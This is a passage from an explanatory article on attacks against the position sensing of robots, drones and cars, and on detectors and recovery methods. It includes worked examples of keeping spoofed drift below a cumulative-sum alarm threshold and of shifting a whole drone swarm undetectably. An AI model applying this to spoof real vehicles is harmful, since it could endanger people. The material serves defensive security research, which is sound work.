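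D-SLAMSpoof, the laser attack by Nagata and colleagues, injects a false wall that moves within this limit. Earlier attacks used a stationary curved wall, whose effects in different directions largely cancelled out. A flat or corner-shaped wall pulls the position estimate consistently in one direction. In simulations on three campus routes, the new attack shifted the estimate by at least 3 m in 87.2% of trials, against 22.8% for the curved wall. An error of 0.29 m can be enough for a car to leave its lane on an ordinary road.

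The team also aimed a real laser at a VLP-16 indoors and reports a success rate of nearly 100% with three SLAM programs. That figure comes from running each program 100 times on the recorded data with different random starting values, not from 100 separate attacks. The team expects the attack to be less effective against sensors with random timing or fingerprints, which the VLP-16 lacks.

### A mirror that swings

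The same team got around fingerprinting with a mirror, which returns the sensor's own pulses. In *MirrorDrift*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) stood a full-length mirror beside an outdoor route and swung it back and forth as an electric wheelchair drove past carrying a Hesai AT128, a LiDAR that uses fingerprinting. The swinging made the reflected points move in ways unrelated to the wheelchair's motion. The researchers swung the mirror by hand because wind made the motor they had built for it unreliable.

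The table gives the position error in metres for the three SLAM programs. The simulations used an older LiDAR with a wider field of view, which the researchers consider the main reason the real-world errors were larger.

| SLAM program | Simulation, no mirror | Simulation, mirror placed at random | Simulation, optimised position | Real wheelchair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 0.06 | 0.43 | 3.31 | 6.03 |
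| FAST-LIO2 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 2.29 | 3.46 |
| GLIM | 0.21 | 0.55 | 2.90 | 4.77 |

In simulation, the points hidden behind the mirror caused errors of at most 0.24 m on their own, while the reflected points alone caused errors of at least 2.24 m. Careful placement brought little benefit once the mirror was more than 3 m from the route. The attack is therefore most practical on narrow paths that a robot uses regularly.

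The attack made FAST-LIO2 and GLIM drift by more than 3 m, even though both already combine LiDAR with an inertial sensor. Nagata and colleagues suggest adding more LiDARs, wheel sensors or satellite positioning, and filtering out reflected points, but they tested none of these defences. They also point out that existing filters are usually designed for a stationary mirror.

### Comparing LiDAR with dead reckoning

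ISD-SLAM, the defence that Nagata and colleagues paired with D-SLAMSpoof, keeps the inertial estimate separate. It combines the differences in direction and speed between SLAM and dead reckoning into one score:

D = w₁·(direction error) + w₂·(speed error).

If *D* exceeds a threshold, the robot discards the SLAM position and continues by dead reckoning. When the attack ends, the software restarts SLAM and joins the new path to the old one.

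In simulation, ISD-SLAM had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.97 on two routes that the researchers had not used for tuning. About one alarm in 25 was false. The researchers did not test the defence on a real vehicle, and they acknowledge that the weights are hard to choose when the route is unknown. The moving mirror would be a natural next test, because it also leaves the inertial readings unchanged.

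Dead reckoning can replace SLAM only briefly. If an accelerometer has a constant error of 0.01 m/s², the position error after *t* seconds is ½ × 0.01 × *t*². That is 0.5 m after 10 seconds but 18 m after a minute. On ground robots, wheel sensors slow this growth, though they give wrong distances when a wheel slips.

### Adding up the residuals

The same kind of check works for other sensors. A motion model predicts the next reading from the machine's last state and its motor commands. For example, a robot at position 20 m moving at 2 m/s should be at 20.2 m after 0.1 seconds. If the sensor gives 20.5 m, the residual *r* is 0.3 m.

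A single large residual may be noise, so many detectors keep a cumulative sum:

S = max(0, S + |r| − b).

The allowance *b* covers ordinary errors, so residuals below *b* reduce the sum *S* and larger ones increase it. The detector raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold.

Suppose *b* is 0.10 m and the threshold is 1.0 m. An attack that produces residuals of 0.30 m adds 0.20 m to the sum at each step. The sum equals the threshold after five steps and exceeds it at the sixth, when it reaches 1.2 m and triggers the alarm. With 10 readings a second, this takes 0.6 seconds.

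### SAVIOR on a drone and a model car

*Detecting attacks against robotic vehicles* (2018) describes an early detector of this type that worked on eleven vehicles, including drones and a ground rover. It used a linear motion model and added up errors within a fixed time window. In *SAVIOR*, Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020) replaced the linear model with the vehicle's actual equations of motion and the time window with a cumulative sum.

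Twelve equations relate a four-rotor drone's rotor speeds to its tilt, speed and position. A simpler set for cars uses the steering angle and acceleration. The researchers fitted the equations to recorded flights to find constants such as the drone's thrust and drag, which they had to do only once per vehicle. An extended Kalman filter, which handles nonlinear equations, then predicted each reading.

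The tests used an Intel Aero drone, a simulated drone and a model rally car that used its camera to follow a line. When false satellite positions drew the drone off course, SAVIOR raised an alarm after 0.2 seconds. On the car, a false image that shifted the line by 0.5 m triggered an alarm after 0.1 seconds. Software replaced the real readings with false ones, so the tests left out the difficulty of injecting a signal into a real sensor.

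In the drone comparison, SAVIOR detected nearly all the attacks with a false positive rate below 2%. At a similar recall, the linear detector's false positive rate was about 40%. Even 2% would be too high for a detector that checks every reading.

Wind also caused false alarms. The motion model assumed still air, so when a simulated gust pushed the drone and its controller corrected for it, the movement no longer matched the motor commands. Adding wind-sensor measurements to the model stopped these false alarms in simulation. The real drone flew in light wind, so its flights did not test this.

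### Drifting too slowly to trigger the alarm

Suppose the attacker in the example produces residuals of only 0.09 m. Each one is below the allowance of 0.10 m, so the sum stays at zero and the alarm never goes off. If the position estimator fully accepts each false reading, the next prediction starts from the shifted position, and the attacker can add another 0.09 m. After 100 steps, or 10 seconds, the estimate is wrong by 9 m. An estimator that moves only halfway towards each reading would still be wrong by 4.5 m.

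An attacker who knows the threshold can cause a slightly larger shift. A first residual of 1.10 m raises the sum to exactly 1.0 m, and residuals of 0.10 m then keep it there. The total shift after 100 steps is 1.10 + 99 × 0.10 = 11 m.

Reducing *b* limits the drift but increases false alarms. If normal residuals average 0.08 m and *b* is 0.05 m, the sum grows by about 0.03 m per step and triggers an alarm after 34 steps even without an attack. SAVIOR's main advantage against slow attacks is its more accurate motion model, which allows a smaller *b*. Quinonez and colleagues tested attackers who stayed just below each detector's threshold. In a 20-second attack on the altitude reading, the drone with the linear detector crashed without an alarm. The drone with SAVIOR changed height slowly and returned to the correct altitude when the attack ended.

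Cars face the same problem. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) studied attacks that send false satellite signals to a car that combines several sensors to find its position. Their method for choosing the attack's settings in advance had an average success rate above 80%.

*Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) describes a program meant to detect slow changes earlier. It predicts a drone's next state, measures the prediction error and averages it over a short window. It raises an alarm when the average is more than 2.5 standard deviations above its normal level. In a simulated flight with slowly growing errors in the inertial sensors, the alarm came after about 12 seconds, compared with about 40 seconds for an ordinary residual detector.

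That would give an operator nearly half a minute more to respond. But if the normal averages followed a bell curve, about 0.6% would exceed the threshold without an attack. The researchers report that the measure remained stable in normal and aggressive flight. Their attacker increased the error at a constant rate and did not adapt to the new detector, so the result doesn't show how much drift a better-informed attacker could hide.

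### When an outside reference is necessary

Some drifts leave no contradiction for a detector to find. Drones that fly in a group can compare the distances between their satellite positions with distances measured by radio. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, consider an attacker who shifts every drone's satellite position by the same amount *c*. The difference between two positions is then

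(x₁ + c) − (x₂ + c) = x₁ − x₂,

so every distance is still correct. No detector that uses only these relative positions and distances can find the shift, however sensitive it is. When Park and Yoo rebuilt a published detector of this kind, it flagged 1.7% of the attacks, which is less than its 5% false positive rate.

Inertial sensors can still provide evidence. A separate monitor that analysed each drone's Kalman filter residuals detected the drift in all 20 simulated attacks at every speed tested, from 2 to 20 cm/s. It also raised a false alarm in one of ten clean runs. The autopilot's built-in check never raised an alarm. Park and Yoo cite a proof by Khazraei and colleagues that an undetected satellite attack can push a single vehicle arbitrarily far off course, so the monitor could still miss a slower or better-designed drift.

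A position reference that doesn't use satellites, such as a radio beacon or a camera that recognises landmarks, makes the common shift visible. But the reference may drift as well. Suppose it can drift by up to 1 cm/s over a 100-second flight, or 1 m in total. The alarm threshold must be at least 1 m to avoid false alarms, and if the reference drifts in the same direction as the attack, it hides another metre. The attacker can therefore shift the drones by 2 m unnoticed. In general, the slowest drift the detector can find is

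v = 2γ/(1 − t/T),

where γ is the reference's drift rate, *t* is the time when the attack starts and *T* is the length of the flight. For an attack that starts after 25 seconds, this gives 2.67 cm/s. Park and Yoo's simulations confirmed the relationship, with measurement noise adding about 1.3 cm/s. The formula applies to their detector and to attacks that grow at a constant rate.

A turn can sometimes also reveal a false position that fits straight driving, as *How Sensor Attacks Transfer Across Lie Groups* (Alisic and Amin, 2026) shows mathematically. If an attack always places a robot 1 m to the left of its true position, the false route is as long as the real one on a straight path. But on a quarter turn to the left with a radius of 10 m, the robot travels 15.7 m while the false route is only 14.1 m long, and the wheel sensors can expose the difference. A false route with the same length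 and turns as the real one, but elsewhere on the map, would still pass this test. The paper demonstrates the theory on a simple vehicle model, not a physical robot.

### What the machine does after an alarm

A ground robot can often stop when a detector raises an alarm. A drone has to stay in the air, relying on stabilising controllers that Zhang and colleagues note may run 400 times a second on inertial data. Landing at once may put it on unsafe ground or within the attacker's reach. Recovery methods therefore try to keep the machine under control without the falsified readings. Choi, Kate and colleagues (2020) tested one such method on six systems, including a real drone and a rover, in *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles*.

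Ignoring every sensor during an attack is risky. Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, attacked two of a drone's five sensors while it used an earlier recovery method that switched off all five. Without current readings, the controller acted as if the drone were still below its target height of 10 m, and the drone climbed to 18 m. In another attack, this time during landing, the drone touched down 15 m from its destination.

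After an alarm, the DeLorean system first identifies the falsified sensors. It checks which of the drone's estimated quantities, such as height or rotation, have unusually large errors, then uses a probabilistic model to work out which sensors could have caused that combination of errors. It replaces those sensors' readings with estimates based on data stored before the attack, and keeps using the other sensors. The stored data must go back further than the longest time a slow attack could remain undetected, or the estimates would start from a false position.

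When several sensors were under attack, DeLorean's diagnosis had a recall of 96% and a false positive rate of 5%. Recovery succeeded in 93% of cases across four real and two simulated vehicles. The diagnosis also serves as a second check on the alarm, and it reduced unnecessary recoveries to a quarter of the number with three other diagnosis methods. This check would help less if one cause, such as a gust of wind, caused errors in both the detector and the diagnosis.

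The tests assumed that the vehicle's path had no obstacles. *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) later tested DeLorean in simulated cities, parks and other settings, counting a recovery as successful if the vehicle finished within 5 m of its destination without crashing or stalling. DeLorean recovered from only about 46% of sudden attacks and 43% of slow ones. Collisions accounted for 81% of its failures after sudden attacks.

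SpecGuard recovered from 92.1% of the sudden attacks and 90.4% of the slow ones in the same kind of test. It uses DeLorean's method to estimate the vehicle's state, but a neural network takes over the steering. The researchers trained the network by trial and error in simulation, rewarding it for obeying twelve rules, such as keeping away from obstacles and staying within a height range. None of its failed recoveries from sudden attacks caused a collision. SpecGuard also recovered a real drone and rover in more than 90% of cases. In these tests, the researchers falsified one sensor at a time in software and did not attack LiDAR, radar or the camera's view of objects.

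A false alarm can also cause harm, because it replaces a working controller with the emergency one. Dash and colleagues deliberately triggered false alarms in 500 simulated drone flights. With SpecGuard, the drone broke none of its rules. A version trained with a reward that recorded only whether the drone obeyed each rule, not by how much, had a violation rate of about 25%.
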